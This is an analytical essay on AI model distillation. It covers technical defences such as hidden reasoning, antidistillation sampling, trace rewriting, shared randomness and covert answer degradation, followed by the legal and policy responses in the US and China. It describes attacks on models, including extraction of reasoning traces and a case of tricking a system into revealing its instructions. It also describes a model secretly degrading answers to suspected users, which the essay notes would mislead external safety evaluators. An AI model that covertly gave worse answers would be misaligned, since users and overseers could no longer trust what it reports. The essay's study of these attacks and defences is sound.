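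A positive result would show that the suspect model had learned from watermarked text, but not that its developer used fraudulent accounts, because Claude's watermark is the same for all customers. The developer might have bought the text from a reseller or found it in a public dataset. As in the dispute over R1, connecting the model to a campaign would require matching the provider's logs with the developer's training data. A Chinese developer has little reason to hand over that data, and an American court may have trouble forcing it to.

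## Can outputs be made less useful for training?

A distiller who escapes detection can train on everything the teacher model wrote. Some defences therefore change the text so that a student model learns less from it. But honest customers receive the same text, and much of what makes it useful to them also makes it good training material.

### Hiding the reasoning

The simplest defence is to withhold the reasoning trace. GPT, Claude and Gemini models return a summary of it instead, with the full final answer (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, also summarises its reasoning between actions, according to leaked source code cited by Libon and colleagues.

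Honest users can no longer check how the model reached its answer. A mathematician can't see which approaches the model tried and rejected, and a programmer whose agent broke something can't read the reasoning behind the change. But summaries also make a model less likely to reveal passwords it has memorised.

Withholding the reasoning protects some skills much better than others. Of the nine defences in *DistillGuard*, only this one substantially lowered the student's performance, and only in mathematics. On HumanEval+, a set of Python problems, the student scored 93.9% without the teacher's reasoning and 91.5% with it. A program is already a worked solution that the provider can't hide from the customer who asked for it.

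Removing the reasoning also made the teacher much less useful to users, as its own score on MATH-500 fell from 78.4% to 12.6%. The teacher, Qwen3-14B, ran with its separate thinking mode switched off, so the reasoning made up most of its answer. Commercial providers will probably avoid most of this loss, because Claude and GPT reason privately before writing a complete answer.

Distillers have tried to get around the restriction. Anthropic reported in February that Moonshot had attempted to extract and reconstruct Claude's reasoning, and researchers have shown that hidden traces can leak. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes a newer restriction that stops new API accounts on several recent Claude models from editing the messages, tools or instructions around a block of Claude's reasoning during a conversation. The rule covers all API accounts on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. Anthropic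 acknowledges that such edits have legitimate uses and offers developers other ways to make some of them.

### Antidistillation sampling

A provider could also show the reasoning but word it so that a student model trained on it performs worse. Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025), at Carnegie Mellon University, developed the best-known method in *Antidistillation Sampling*. The provider doesn't know which student a distiller will train, so it uses a small model of its own as a proxy.

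1. The provider chooses a skill to protect, such as mathematics, and measures the proxy's loss ℓ on it. It computes the gradient g = ∇ℓ(θ), the direction in which a change to the proxy's weights θ increases that loss fastest.
2. It makes a second copy of the proxy with weights θ + εg, where ε is a very small number. This copy is slightly worse at mathematics.
3. Each time the teacher is about to write a token, the provider compares the probabilities that the two copies give to every candidate x:

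Δ̂(x) = [log q(x; θ + εg) − log q(x; θ)] / ε

4. It then draws the token from the adjusted distribution

P(x) = (1/Z) · exp(log p(x)/T + λΔ̂(x))

Here q is the proxy's probability, p is the teacher's, and T is the temperature. All of them depend on the text so far, and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. λ sets the strength of the defence, and at λ = 0 the teacher generates text normally.

Δ̂ estimates how much harm a token would do as training material. Training the proxy on x moves its weights in the direction ∇log q(x), so a small step of size η changes the loss by about η g·∇log q(x). The product g·∇log q(x) is also the rate at which x becomes more probable when the weights move along g. Training on a token that is more probable under the worsened copy than under the proxy would therefore make the proxy worse. The provider can use this comparison instead of training and retesting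 the proxy for every token in the vocabulary.

The effect depends heavily on the size of λ. Suppose the teacher assigns 99.9% probability to the correct next token, "30", and 0.1% to the irrelevant word "fiber". With T = 1 and λΔ̂ equal to 0 for "30" and 0.8 for "fiber", the probability of "fiber" rises only to 0.2%. With λ ten times larger, it rises to 75%. A low λ therefore mostly changes the text where the teacher was undecided between several acceptable words, while a high λ produces nonsense.

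Savani and colleagues used DeepSeek's 7B distilled Qwen model as the teacher, a 3B Qwen model as the proxy and a 3B Llama model as the student. The teacher could still solve 70% of problems, but training on its traces left the student worse than before distillation. Raising the temperature did the same damage only when the teacher's accuracy fell to 20%. The proxy and the student came from different model families, which is encouraging because a provider has to guess which model a distiller will train.

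In a talk with the same title, Kolter (2025), one of the method's inventors, described the loss of text quality as moderate. The published examples seem worse than that. With the teacher at 82% accuracy, the reasoning about a girl saving for a wallet is readable, though the answer calls her "Stingy Betty". At 71%, the output repeats the word "fiber" and includes a refusal to discuss painting sales before solving the problem correctly.

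*Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) uses the term "anti-distillation hacking" for outputs in which the final answer is right but the reasoning is incoherent or switches languages. A defence can therefore preserve the teacher's accuracy and still ruin the explanation a customer wanted. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) aims to make the altered traces harder to recognise, which would make them less jarring to read and harder for a distiller to filter out.

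### Rewriting the trace afterwards

Several newer methods edit the teacher's finished text and leave its sampling unchanged. Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) had a second model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, rewrite each solution in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*. They automated the search for the most damaging rewriting instruction. One model proposed instructions, the researchers trained proxy students on the rewritten text, and the instructions that reduced the students' performance most guided the next proposals.

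Students trained on traces rewritten with the best instruction scored below 20% on both GSM8K and MATH, in one case 61 points lower than with the original traces. The teacher's accuracy rose by about 3% on GSM8K and 22% on MATH because the rewriting model corrected the teacher's mistakes. That gain depends on the rewriter being much stronger than the 7B teacher, and a provider protecting its best model has no stronger model to do the rewriting.

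The same method can plant a watermark. Ma and colleagues inserted a secret association between a trigger and a target phrase into 10% of the traces, then checked whether students produced the target when given the trigger. With five test questions, they detected the watermark in every trial on an 8B Llama student and in 55% of trials on a 3B one, with no false alarms on undistilled models. With twenty questions, the 3B detection rate rose to 99%, but the 8B false-alarm rate rose to 2%.

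In *Answer-then-Edit*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2026) use a small model to reduce the solution to a graph of short claims and the links between them. A program then merges some of the steps at random, and the teacher rewrites the result as dense, formal prose, followed by the original final answer. The researchers compared their method with antidistillation sampling and with DOGe, a 2025 method that retrains the teacher's last layer. The table shows percent accuracy on GSM8K.

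| Method | Teacher | Llama-3.2-3B student | Qwen2.5-1.5B student |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 90.7 | 66.3 | 74.2 |
| Antidistillation sampling | 71.7 | 28.4 | 38.9 |
| DOGe | 91.8 | 61.9 | 72.8 |
| Answer-then-Edit | 90.7 | 19.0 | 11.2 |

On MMLU-Pro, which covers many academic subjects, Answer-then-Edit lowered the Llama student's score from 30.1% to 9.0%, again without reducing the teacher's accuracy. It roughly doubles the processing time for each answer but is still faster than antidistillation sampling.

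The method harms users more than its unchanged accuracy suggests. It instructs the teacher to suppress intermediate steps and write less transparently, which would also make it harder for a person to learn mathematics from the answer. Li and colleagues had ChatGPT rate how natural the traces sounded. The ratings fell by at most 6.2%, compared with 27 to 47% for antidistillation sampling, but a trace can sound natural and still explain the answer poorly.

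### Sharing randomness between accounts

Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling, from Diao and colleagues, reduces the variety of answers a distiller can collect across many accounts without degrading any single answer. A model's answer depends on the prompt and on the random numbers it uses to choose words. The provider sorts prompts into groups by meaning and counts each account's requests in each group. Each account's first request in a group uses the same random numbers, its second uses another shared set, and so on. A customer with one account still gets normal, varied answers, while a distiller who sends similar prompts from hundreds of accounts gets many near-copies.

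In the simplest case, with no prompts, if K accounts each make T requests, together they receive only T different outputs instead of KT. The theoretical bound on the student's generalisation error, the gap between its performance on training data and on new data, shrinks like 1/√T instead of 1/√(KT). With 50 accounts, the main term of the bound is about seven times larger. For real prompts, the theory predicts substantial protection only if the distiller has many more accounts than groups of prompts, so a campaign whose prompts span many groups would be less affected.

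Diao and colleagues tested this with a 397-billion-parameter Qwen teacher and ten wordings of each question. Prompts in the same group shared their random numbers 70% of the time, to imitate imperfect sorting.

| Test and student | Before distillation | Ordinary sampling | Shared randomness | Share of gain that remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B | 43.6% | 73.4% | 62.7% | 64% |
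| GSM8K, DeepSeek-Math-7B | 23.7% | 73.2% | 60.1% | 74% |
| MATH, Llama-3.1-8B | 13.5% | 28.2% | 22.5% | 61% |
| MATH, DeepSeek-Math-7B | 6.2% | 32.7% | 27.6% | 81% |
| HumanEval, Qwen2.5-7B | 56.7% | 72.0% | 65.2% | 56% |

The students kept more than half of their gains in every case, so the method makes distillation less efficient without preventing it. It may still be worthwhile, since ordinary customers lose so little by it. Diao and colleagues acknowledge that a distiller who worked out the grouping could spread its requests to avoid the effect.

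### Tests against better-prepared distillers

*DistillGuard* concludes that defences applied to a model's output are generally insufficient. It trained a student, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on 10,000 answers from a teacher, Qwen3-14B. Besides removing the reasoning, it tested paraphrasing the answers, replacing some with plausible wrong ones, and cutting them short. The versions described here are the strongest of each defence.

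| Change to the answers | Student, MATH-500 | Student, HumanEval+ | Teacher, MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 91.5% | 78.4% |
| Heavy paraphrasing | 69.4% | 90.2% | 72.2% |
| 30% wrong answers | 66.6% | 93.9% | 60.0% |
| Cut at 512 tokens | 64.4% | 93.3% | 68.2% |

The wrong answers hurt customers much more than the student. But the student and teacher were both Qwen models, and the defences might work better against an unrelated student. *DistillGuard* also didn't test antidistillation sampling, and its paraphraser was designed to preserve meaning, not to harm the student as Ma and colleagues' rewriter was.

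Libon and colleagues tested antidistillation sampling with the same models and GSM8K problems as its inventors. They argue that nobody can judge whether a defence works without specifying the distiller's resources, which include a query budget (the number of requests it can make) and a data budget (the number of different prompts it has). The inventors' evaluation set both to 5,231, so the distiller asked each question once and trained on whatever answer it got.

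Under those conditions, the defence reduced the student's accuracy by about 40% and the teacher's by about 20%. When Libon and colleagues merely deleted repetitive passages from the traces, the student again did better than an undistilled model at every strength that kept the teacher's accuracy at 70% or more. When they allowed twice as many queries as prompts, so that they could ask again after a wrong answer, the student recovered almost completely at the three weakest settings. At API prices, doubling the queries would raise the cost of a dataset as large as DeepSeek's from about $65,000 to $130,000, which is little for a company.

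The defence makes more answers wrong, so honest customers have to repeat their questions. A provider therefore can't reasonably assume that distillers will ask only once. At stronger settings, a distiller recovered nearly all the student's accuracy by making only as many requests as an honest customer would need. The defence also largely failed when a customer could specify how an answer begins, which DeepSeek's API allows and Anthropic's newest models don't.

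Ma and colleagues' rewriting held up better in their own tests. Paraphrasing the rewritten traces made the student models perform even worse, and so did a training method that gives more weight to the important steps. But the paraphraser was a small tool from 2021, and a large developer could use a much more capable one.

Javaheri and colleagues object that nearly all such tests stop too early, since a serious developer would continue with reinforcement learning. They used antidistillation sampling at strengths that cut a small Qwen teacher's performance by 10%, 30% and 86%, and trained a 0.5B student on the resulting traces. After reinforcement learning, the students from the two weaker settings were almost as good as one trained on clean traces. Only the strongest setting did lasting damage, and nobody would pay for a teacher that had lost 86% of its performance. In similar tests with a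 3B Llama student, summarising the reasoning also gave little protection after reinforcement learning.

These experiments tested only mathematics, using student models of at most 3 billion parameters. The newer rewriting methods might survive the same test. None of this research covers the long coding sessions that distillers reportedly want most. Those sessions are probably harder to protect, because the customer needs the commands and the finished program to work.

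A provider can avoid this conflict only by withdrawing a model from general sale or by refusing requests on particular subjects. Javaheri and colleagues consider refusals sensible for cybersecurity, where Claude Fable 5's refusals reportedly stopped Zhipu from collecting the model's skills. A provider could hardly refuse ordinary programming requests, though.

### Worse answers for suspected distillers

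Defences that make answers worse for everyone are hard to sell, so a provider may prefer to use them only on suspects. Anthropic tried something like this in June 2026 with Fable 5, which, according to WinBuzzer (2026), could degrade or alter its answers to suspected distillers without telling them. Anthropic described the safeguard as covering "frontier LLM development", which is broader and could include researchers who did not intend to distil Claude.

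After complaints, Anthropic apologised and said it had made "the wrong tradeoff", Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported for Fortune. It announced that it would instead visibly route flagged requests to the older Claude Opus 4.8. Honest customers can then see what happened and rephrase the request or complain. But distillers also learn that Anthropic has flagged them, and they still receive answers from a strong teacher model.

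The US agencies' September advisory told providers to consider the hidden approach when they are highly confident that a customer is distilling, CyberInsider reports. According to the same article, distillers already run quality checks designed to catch altered answers. A developer that keeps only solutions with verified answers, as DeepSeek did for R1, would also discard many of the bad ones. Customers who ask because they don't know the answer can't filter out bad solutions this way.

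High confidence is therefore essential. In the earlier example of a detector with a 1% false-alarm rate, more than 80% of the flagged accounts belonged to honest customers. A customer whose account is closed can appeal, but one who receives a subtly wrong calculation may use it. Even a correct decision about a reseller's account would affect the students and programmers who share it with a distiller.

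Silent changes would also undermine outside testing. Evaluators send thousands of similar prompts, sometimes from several accounts, and in Khilar's simulations such testing set off the alarm about as often as distillation did. Suppose a model can complete 60% of a set of dangerous tasks, but the provider secretly degrades 30% of the evaluator's requests, and the success rate on those drops to 40%. The evaluator would measure 54% and publish an underestimate of the danger. If the downgrades were visible, the evaluator could exclude those requests.

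Shared randomness would cause a milder version of this problem, because evaluators with many accounts would see less varied outputs than they expected. Diao and colleagues recommend giving evaluators approved access without shared randomness. Approved access could also exempt them from silent downgrades, but they would have to identify themselves to the provider, and their results might no longer apply to the model ordinary customers get.

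## Are bans in terms of service enforceable against developers abroad?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all forbid customers to train competing models on their outputs. A provider that identifies a distiller can close the distiller's accounts and sue. An American court could probably enforce these bans against a company that does business in the United States. They are much harder to enforce against a Chinese developer that used other people's accounts and keeps its assets in China.

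### What the terms forbid

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* govern its API, and Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* govern the Gemini API. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) apply to individual ChatGPT users, while businesses sign a separate agreement with a similar ban.

| Provider | Forbidden use | Exceptions | Regional limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | "Use Output to develop models that compete with OpenAI" | for businesses, classifiers they keep to themselves and fine-tuning of OpenAI's own models | supported countries only |
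| Anthropic | building "a competing product or service", including training competing models | uses that Anthropic expressly approves | supported regions only, and no companies under Chinese control |
| Google | "develop models that compete with the Services" | none in the clause | available regions only |

The business exceptions come from the May 2025 version of OpenAI's agreement. According to ConductAtlas, a site that archives companies' terms, OpenAI's current business terms date from 1 January 2026 and Google's from 23 March 2026, and Google still prohibits developing competing models.

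Anthropic's regional rule is the strictest. Since September 2025 it has barred any company more than 50% owned by companies from an unsupported region, such as China, wherever it operates. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) gives distillation as one of the reasons.

It is less clear which kinds of training are permitted. Anthropic's *Can I use my Outputs to train an AI model?* allows customers to build tools for classification, summarisation and search, but forbids building general-purpose chatbots and using outputs as "training targets". Read literally, the article both allows and forbids training a classifier on Claude's labels, because those labels are training targets.

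The contracts also leave room for argument about timing. Anthropic's clause forbids a customer to access Claude in order to build a competitor, which arguably doesn't cover someone who collected answers for another purpose and trained on them later. OpenAI avoids this problem by restricting the output itself. But its May 2025 agreement doesn't list the use restrictions among the clauses that survive termination. A customer could therefore claim that the ban ended with the contract, though any training before that date would still be a breach. Anthropic's list omits its restrictions too, but includes any provision that must survive to fulfill its purpose.

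### Breach of contract

To win a contract claim, a provider must show that the defendant agreed to the terms, broke them and caused a loss. An employee who opens an account under a false name still accepts the terms, and the employer is probably bound if the employee was acting on its instructions. However, the provider has to prove that connection. Most of the traffic Anthropic reported also came through resellers, whose customers have a contract with the reseller and perhaps none with Anthropic.

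The provider could instead accuse the developer of inducing the reseller to break its contract. Under California law, the provider would have to show that the developer knew about the contract and acted intentionally to cause the breach. Knowledge should be fairly easy to prove, since every large AI developer knows what these terms say. The claim is weaker against a company that bought finished transcripts, as Anthropic says SenseTime did, because the reseller may have recorded them before the buyer appeared. Someone who downloads a public dataset of Claude's answers probably hasn't agreed to any terms or induced a breach.

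Limits on damages also weaken enforcement, at least for Anthropic. Its terms exclude lost profits and limit either side's liability to the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. Suppose a distiller spent $108,000 on Claude Opus 4.5 for a dataset as large as the one DeepSeek used to train the models it distilled from R1. If the distiller lost the case, it would owe at most another $108,000 in damages. A reseller's account that ran entirely on free credits would have paid no fees, so its limit would be zero.

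Anthropic might avoid the limit on damages by proving fraud. In *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw* (2025), the California Supreme Court held that a contract can't limit damages for wilful injury when the defendant violated a duty independent of the contract, but can limit damages for a pure breach of contract. A lie about identity could count as fraud, though the limit would still protect an honest customer who only broke the training ban.

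OpenAI can seek more in damages under its May 2025 agreement, which allows claims for lost profits when a customer breaks the use restrictions and removes the overall limit on liability for wilful misconduct. It would still have to show how much business it lost because of the distillation. That requires an estimate of how much of the distilled model's capability came from GPT, which is as uncertain in court as it is in the debate over Chinese AI progress.

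Both companies send most disputes to arbitration but keep the right to ask a court for an injunction, which could order a developer to stop distilling their models or selling the student model. Such an order could be worth far more than damages if the developer has a reason to obey it.

### Copyright

Unlike terms of service, copyright binds people who never agreed to it. But American copyright requires a human author, as a federal appeals court confirmed in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), and no person writes Claude's answers. The US Copyright Office concluded the same year that writing prompts does not, by itself, generally make the user the author of the output.

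Providers have also given up whatever rights they might have in their models' outputs. OpenAI and Anthropic transfer theirs to the customer, and Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2024) state that Google "won't claim ownership" of generated content. Anthropic makes the transfer conditional on compliance with its terms, so it may keep its rights in a distiller's outputs, if it has any. Chinese law wouldn't necessarily help providers. The Beijing Internet Court recognised copyright in an AI-generated image in 2023, but gave it to the person who had written the prompts, who in a distillation campaign would be the distiller.

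The absence of copyright can also put the contract claim at risk, because federal copyright law overrides some state-law claims that try to control copying as a copyright owner would. In 2024, a federal judge in California partly relied on this principle when he dismissed claims by the social network X against Bright Data, a company that had scraped its public posts. Other courts have reasoned that a contract differs from copyright because it binds only those who agree to it. A ban on building competitors is more likely to survive than a ban on copying, because it targets a particular use of the text.

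### Trade secrets

Information is a trade secret under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act if it is valuable because it is secret and its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. Claude's weights should qualify, but a distiller never obtains them. Claude's answers are a much weaker candidate, since Anthropic gives them to customers and its terms classify them as the customer's confidential information. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* calls it a "novel question" whether systematically extracted outputs can be trade secrets. Hidden reasoning traces are probably the best candidate because providers deliberately withhold them.

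The provider must also show that the defendant used improper means. The Act's definition includes misrepresentation but excludes reverse engineering, which means taking apart or studying a product to learn how it works. A developer that bought access under its own name could argue that it had only studied what Claude does. This defence is much weaker for a developer that lied about its identity and location.

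*Compulife v. Newman*, an insurance case, gives providers some support. The defendants had used a bot to copy millions of insurance quotes from a website where anyone could request one. A federal appeals court held in 2020 that the quotes' public availability did not by itself make the copying lawful, and in 2024 it upheld a judgment against the defendants. By analogy, millions of Claude's answers might be protected even if a single answer isn't. The analogy is imperfect because Compulife's quotes came from an existing secret database, and copying enough of them reproduced part of it. Claude has no stored collection of answers, and a student model only approximates its behaviour.

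### Computer misuse

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main American law against hacking, applies to people who access a computer without authorisation or exceed the access they have. Breaching terms of service is usually not enough to violate it. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police officer who searched a database for a forbidden purpose did not violate the Act, because he was entitled to search that database. A customer who uses a valid account to train a competing model seems to be in a similar position.

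A distiller that returns after the provider has shut it out faces much greater legal risk. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a federal appeals court found that a company had violated the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) by continuing to access Facebook after a formal demand to stop and changing IP addresses to get around a block. Anthropic describes banned accounts that distillers quickly replaced, and it blocks access from China. Just Security therefore considers the CFAA a more direct fit than trade-secret law. Before suing, a provider would do well to send the developer a letter expressly withdrawing permission, so the developer can't say it thought only the reseller's account was banned.

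Maldonado is more pessimistic in *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, arguing that the CFAA and trade-secret law are probably insufficient against coordinated, state-affiliated extraction. The two views are compatible, because a law can cover the conduct and still fail to deter people beyond the reach of American courts. The CFAA is also a poor way to recover commercial losses. A private plaintiff must show at least $5,000 in losses within a year. Investigation and repair costs count, but sales lost to a competing model probably don't.

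### Lawsuits so far

Lichtenberg's *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* (2026) reported that Anthropic had not announced a lawsuit against DeepSeek, Moonshot or MiniMax by 24 February 2026, the day after it accused them. In May, Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) noted that there was still no clear precedent on whether distilling a competitor's model infringes intellectual property.

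In February 2025, the American medical-AI company OpenEvidence sued Pathway Medical, a Canadian competitor. OpenEvidence alleged that someone at Pathway had posed as a health professional and tricked its system into revealing its confidential instructions. The claims were breach of contract, misappropriation of trade secrets and violation of the CFAA, which a distillation case would probably also involve. But the instructions were a specific secret text, which is easier to protect than a model's ordinary answers.

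### Getting a judgment that counts in China

A plaintiff in an American lawsuit must formally deliver the court papers to the defendant, a step known as service. China belongs to the Hague Service Convention but does not accept service by post, so papers for a company there normally go through the Chinese Ministry of Justice, which can take many months. American judges have sometimes allowed service by email instead, though they disagree about whether the Convention permits it. A plaintiff who serves papers by email may win by default, but a Chinese court may then refuse to recognise the judgment because the defendant was never properly summoned.

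Anthropic's terms require arbitration in San Francisco under California law for most customers, and in Dublin under Irish law for Europeans. Arbitration helps against a Chinese defendant because China has joined the New York Convention, which obliges its courts to enforce foreign arbitral awards with limited exceptions. One exception is the lack of a valid arbitration agreement, and a developer that bought access from a reseller would argue that it never signed one.

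No treaty requires China to enforce American court judgments, but Chinese courts can do so on the basis of reciprocity, as a Wuhan court did in 2017 with a judgment from California. However, guidance from China's Supreme People's Court, issued at the end of 2021, excludes intellectual-property and unfair-competition cases from its general rules on recognition. It also allows courts to refuse to enforce damages that exceed the actual loss. An arbitral award for breach of contract is therefore the most likely to be enforced in China, but under Anthropic's terms it would also be for the smallest amount.

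A provider might do better to pursue assets outside the developer's home country. Alibaba has American subsidiaries and shares listed in New York, so it would find it hard to ignore an American court. DeepSeek has much less to lose abroad. American trade-secret law can also cover foreign sales if part of the misappropriation took place in the United States. A federal appeals court applied this rule in 2024 against Hytera, a Chinese radio maker that had used Motorola's trade secrets in products it marketed at American trade shows.

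Providers could also sue in China. The country's revised Anti-Unfair Competition Law, in force since October 2025, forbids companies from using fraud or evading technical protections to obtain data that a competitor lawfully holds. The law's wording fits the alleged campaigns quite well, but Anthropic would have to persuade a Chinese court that it holds the data lawfully and suffers competitive harm in a market where it refuses to sell. It would probably also have to hand over account records.

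### Places where local law overrides the ban

Even countries with a strong rule of law may refuse to enforce these clauses. World Programming, a British company, bought copies of software from the American company SAS, studied how it worked and wrote a program that did the same things. European law allows the lawful user of a program to study how it works, and English courts held that SAS's licence could not take that right away. An American jury nevertheless found that World Programming had obtained its licence by fraud, and the court tripled the award to $79 million. In 2018, the High Court in London refused to enforce it. An American court then barred World Programming from selling to new American customers until it paid, and an appeals court upheld that order in 2020.

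This dispute resembles distillation more closely than most copyright cases do, because World Programming reproduced a competitor's functions without copying its code. It also shows that, even in a friendly country, an American provider may be unable to collect its money but can still shut the defendant out of the American market.

Japan and Singapore have well-known copyright exceptions for text and data mining, the computer analysis of large collections of works. Article 30-4 of Japan's Copyright Act allows people to use works for data analysis, including AI training, unless this would unreasonably harm the copyright owner. The article doesn't address whether a contract can forbid such use, and lawyers disagree. In Singapore's Copyright Act 2021, section 244 permits copying for "computational data analysis", and section 187 voids contract terms that exclude or restrict that permission.

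A distiller in Singapore could thus argue that Anthropic's training ban is void there. However, the exception requires lawful access to the material, and the Act gives getting around a paywall as an example of unlawful access. Using fake accounts or evading regional blocks would probably also make access unlawful. More fundamentally, these exceptions permit the use of copyright works. If Claude's answers have no copyright, using them requires no exception, so section 187 would not override the ban. The law would help most with human-written training data, which every developer needs but which has little to do with distillation.

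For distillation, a permissive jurisdiction is therefore more likely to be one whose courts won't enforce American judgments or identify who used an account than one with a broad copyright exception.

### The fairness objection

Many people responded to Anthropic's accusations by pointing out that American companies had trained their own models on other people's work without permission. Just Security recounts that Elon Musk called Anthropic "guilty of stealing training data at massive scale". In September 2025, Anthropic had agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion over pirated books, about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 works. Lichtenberg also mentions a separate case over content scraped from Reddit.

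Fudan University accuses the United States of a double standard, noting that Stanford's Alpaca and Berkeley's Vicuna also learned from GPT's outputs without anyone calling it theft. Its other example is Composer 2, which the American company Cursor built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. This comparison is weaker because Cursor started from weights that Moonshot had released for others to build on, so it didn't need to distil anything.

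Just Security answers that the Chinese campaigns involved tens of thousands of fraudulent accounts, and that authors can sue American companies in American courts. The second point is stronger, because the authors whose books Anthropic pirated received compensation, whereas Anthropic may never be able to collect from DeepSeek. The first point is limited by the same case, which shows that data can be obtained improperly without deception or evasion. Just Security also argues that the US government has a security interest in stopping distillation whatever the companies did. That interest may justify government action, but it doesn't make the companies' complaint fairer.

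The companies' legal defence of their own training makes it harder for them to argue that distillation infringes copyright. In June 2025, a federal judge ruled that Anthropic's training on books it had bought was fair use, meaning it didn't need the authors' permission. If training on a novel is fair use, it is hard to see why training on Claude's answers would infringe copyright. A provider can reply that its complaint is about breach of contract and false identities, not copyright, and that a distilled model competes directly with the original model, while a language model rarely replaces a particular novel.

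An objection based on Anthropic's treatment of authors would probably not defeat a lawsuit against Moonshot. American courts can refuse an injunction to a plaintiff with "unclean hands", but the plaintiff's misconduct normally has to concern the same dispute, and Anthropic's treatment of authors has little to do with whether Moonshot lied to open an account.

### The competition objection

These clauses also prevent honest customers from competing with their supplier. Anthropic defends them by arguing that customers would otherwise use its infrastructure and investment to build direct competitors. But its ban covers any "competing product or service", not only models. Anthropic sells a coding agent, so a small company that builds another coding agent on Claude arguably breaks the terms, even if it doesn't train a model. The ban also covers more products whenever Anthropic enters a new market.

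A customer can't easily avoid such a clause by switching to another leading provider, since OpenAI and Google have similar ones. But it can use open-weight models, and DeepSeek's licence for R1 expressly allows distillation. The bans may push American start-ups to distil Chinese models instead.

California law gives customers a possible defence, because the state's Business and Professions Code voids any contract that restrains someone from engaging in a lawful business. But in *Ixchel Pharma v. Biogen* (2020), the California Supreme Court held that agreements between businesses are void only if they harm competition more than they help it. A provider would argue that without the ban it would have less reason to invest in frontier models, or would sell access to fewer people, while a customer would argue that a handful of companies are using their contracts to keep out new competitors. The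 customer's case should be stronger against a provider with a large market share and a very broad clause.

If a court did strike down a training ban, the accused Chinese companies would gain less than an American start-up would, because they would still face claims that they used false identities and evaded blocks. Those claims don't depend on whether a customer may build a competitor.

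## What have governments done, and do compute thresholds reach distilled models?

Governments can put pressure on a foreign distiller that a private plaintiff can't, such as by blocking its chip purchases or freezing its assets. In 2026 the White House publicly accused Chinese developers of distillation and members of Congress drafted penalties, but as of early December nobody seems to have imposed those penalties on a company for distilling. The EU, California and New York have laws that cover powerful AI models generally. These laws mostly identify such models by the compute used to train them, so they can leave out a model that got much of its ability from a larger one.

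### The White House memorandum

On 23 April 2026, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, sent the heads of federal departments NSTM-4, a memorandum on adversarial distillation. The memo alleged "industrial-scale" campaigns and the deliberate removal of safeguards. Kratsios conceded in it that models distilled this way "do not replicate the full performance of the original", Asia Times reports.

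According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026), NSTM-4 commits the administration to telling American AI companies who is distilling their models and how, helping the companies coordinate, and developing best practices with them. It also promises to "explore a range of measures" to hold foreign actors accountable, but doesn't commit to any specific measure. *AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), a policy memo from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), points out that NSTM-4 names no legal authority for punishing distillers and no enforcement plan. NSTM-4 also doesn't address chips, which distillers need to train models on the answers they collect.

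The next day, the State Department reportedly told American diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and sent Beijing a formal message. The warnings could matter because some of the resellers and other intermediaries operate in countries other than China, and the United States needs local help to shut them down. In June, President Trump signed NSPM-11, a memorandum on military AI that also calls for protecting frontier models from Chinese distillation, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster*.

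### The House and Senate bills

Representatives Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar had introduced the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, or H.R. 8283, in the House of Representatives on 15 April. It defines a "model extraction attack" as the unauthorised extraction of a closed model's capabilities to build or improve another model, where the person doing it also does at least one of the following:

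- gets around technical controls, identity checks or regional blocks;
- uses fraudulent, misrepresented or unauthorised credentials;
- breaks terms that specifically forbid using the model's outputs to train another model.

Officials may infer the purpose from the volume and timing of the requests, their focus on particular skills, coordination across several accounts, or a match with another model's development schedule. Anthropic relied on much the same clues when it accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax.

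The bill protects only American-owned models and targets only foreigners, though not just Chinese ones. A company in any country becomes an "entity of concern" by attempting a model extraction attack, so a distiller would not escape the bill by moving to a permissive jurisdiction. The bill also covers foreign resellers who knowingly help such entities get around a provider's regional restrictions. It exempts services that do nothing except hide a user's location to protect free expression.

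Within 180 days of the bill becoming law, officials would have to determine who has conducted these attacks and which resellers have helped. They would report to Congress 30 days later, with annual updates for three years. The government would also publish an "AI Model Extraction Attackers List". The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 43–0 on 22 April, after an amendment that moved most of the State Department's duties to the Commerce Department.

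Senators Bill Hagerty and Andy Kim and two colleagues introduced a Senate version, the *Blocking Large-scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts Act of 2026* (BLADE Act), on 5 August. It has a nearly identical definition but much stricter penalties.

| | House bill (H.R. 8283) | Senate bill (S. 5252) |
|---|---|---|
| Last reported step | committee approval, 22 April 2026 | referral to the Banking Committee, 5 August 2026 |
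| Entity List | a committee of officials votes on whether to add a company | officials must add every company identified |
| Freezing of assets | the president may do it | the president must do it |
| Way out | officials can decline to act | the president can waive a penalty after certifying to Congress that this is in the national interest |

The House bill's Entity List provision requires a vote only on companies that officials identify as attackers or resellers after completing their first assessment, a limit the Senate bill does not have. Under the House bill, the campaigns already reported in 2026 would therefore not lead to a vote unless the companies continued them or officials identified the companies again later. The president could still freeze the assets of companies named in the first assessment.

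The two bills may also differ on whether they cover buying transcripts. The House definition refers to "querying" a model, which SenseTime did not do if, as Anthropic alleges, it only bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude. The Senate bill instead uses "extraction", which a prosecutor could interpret more broadly.

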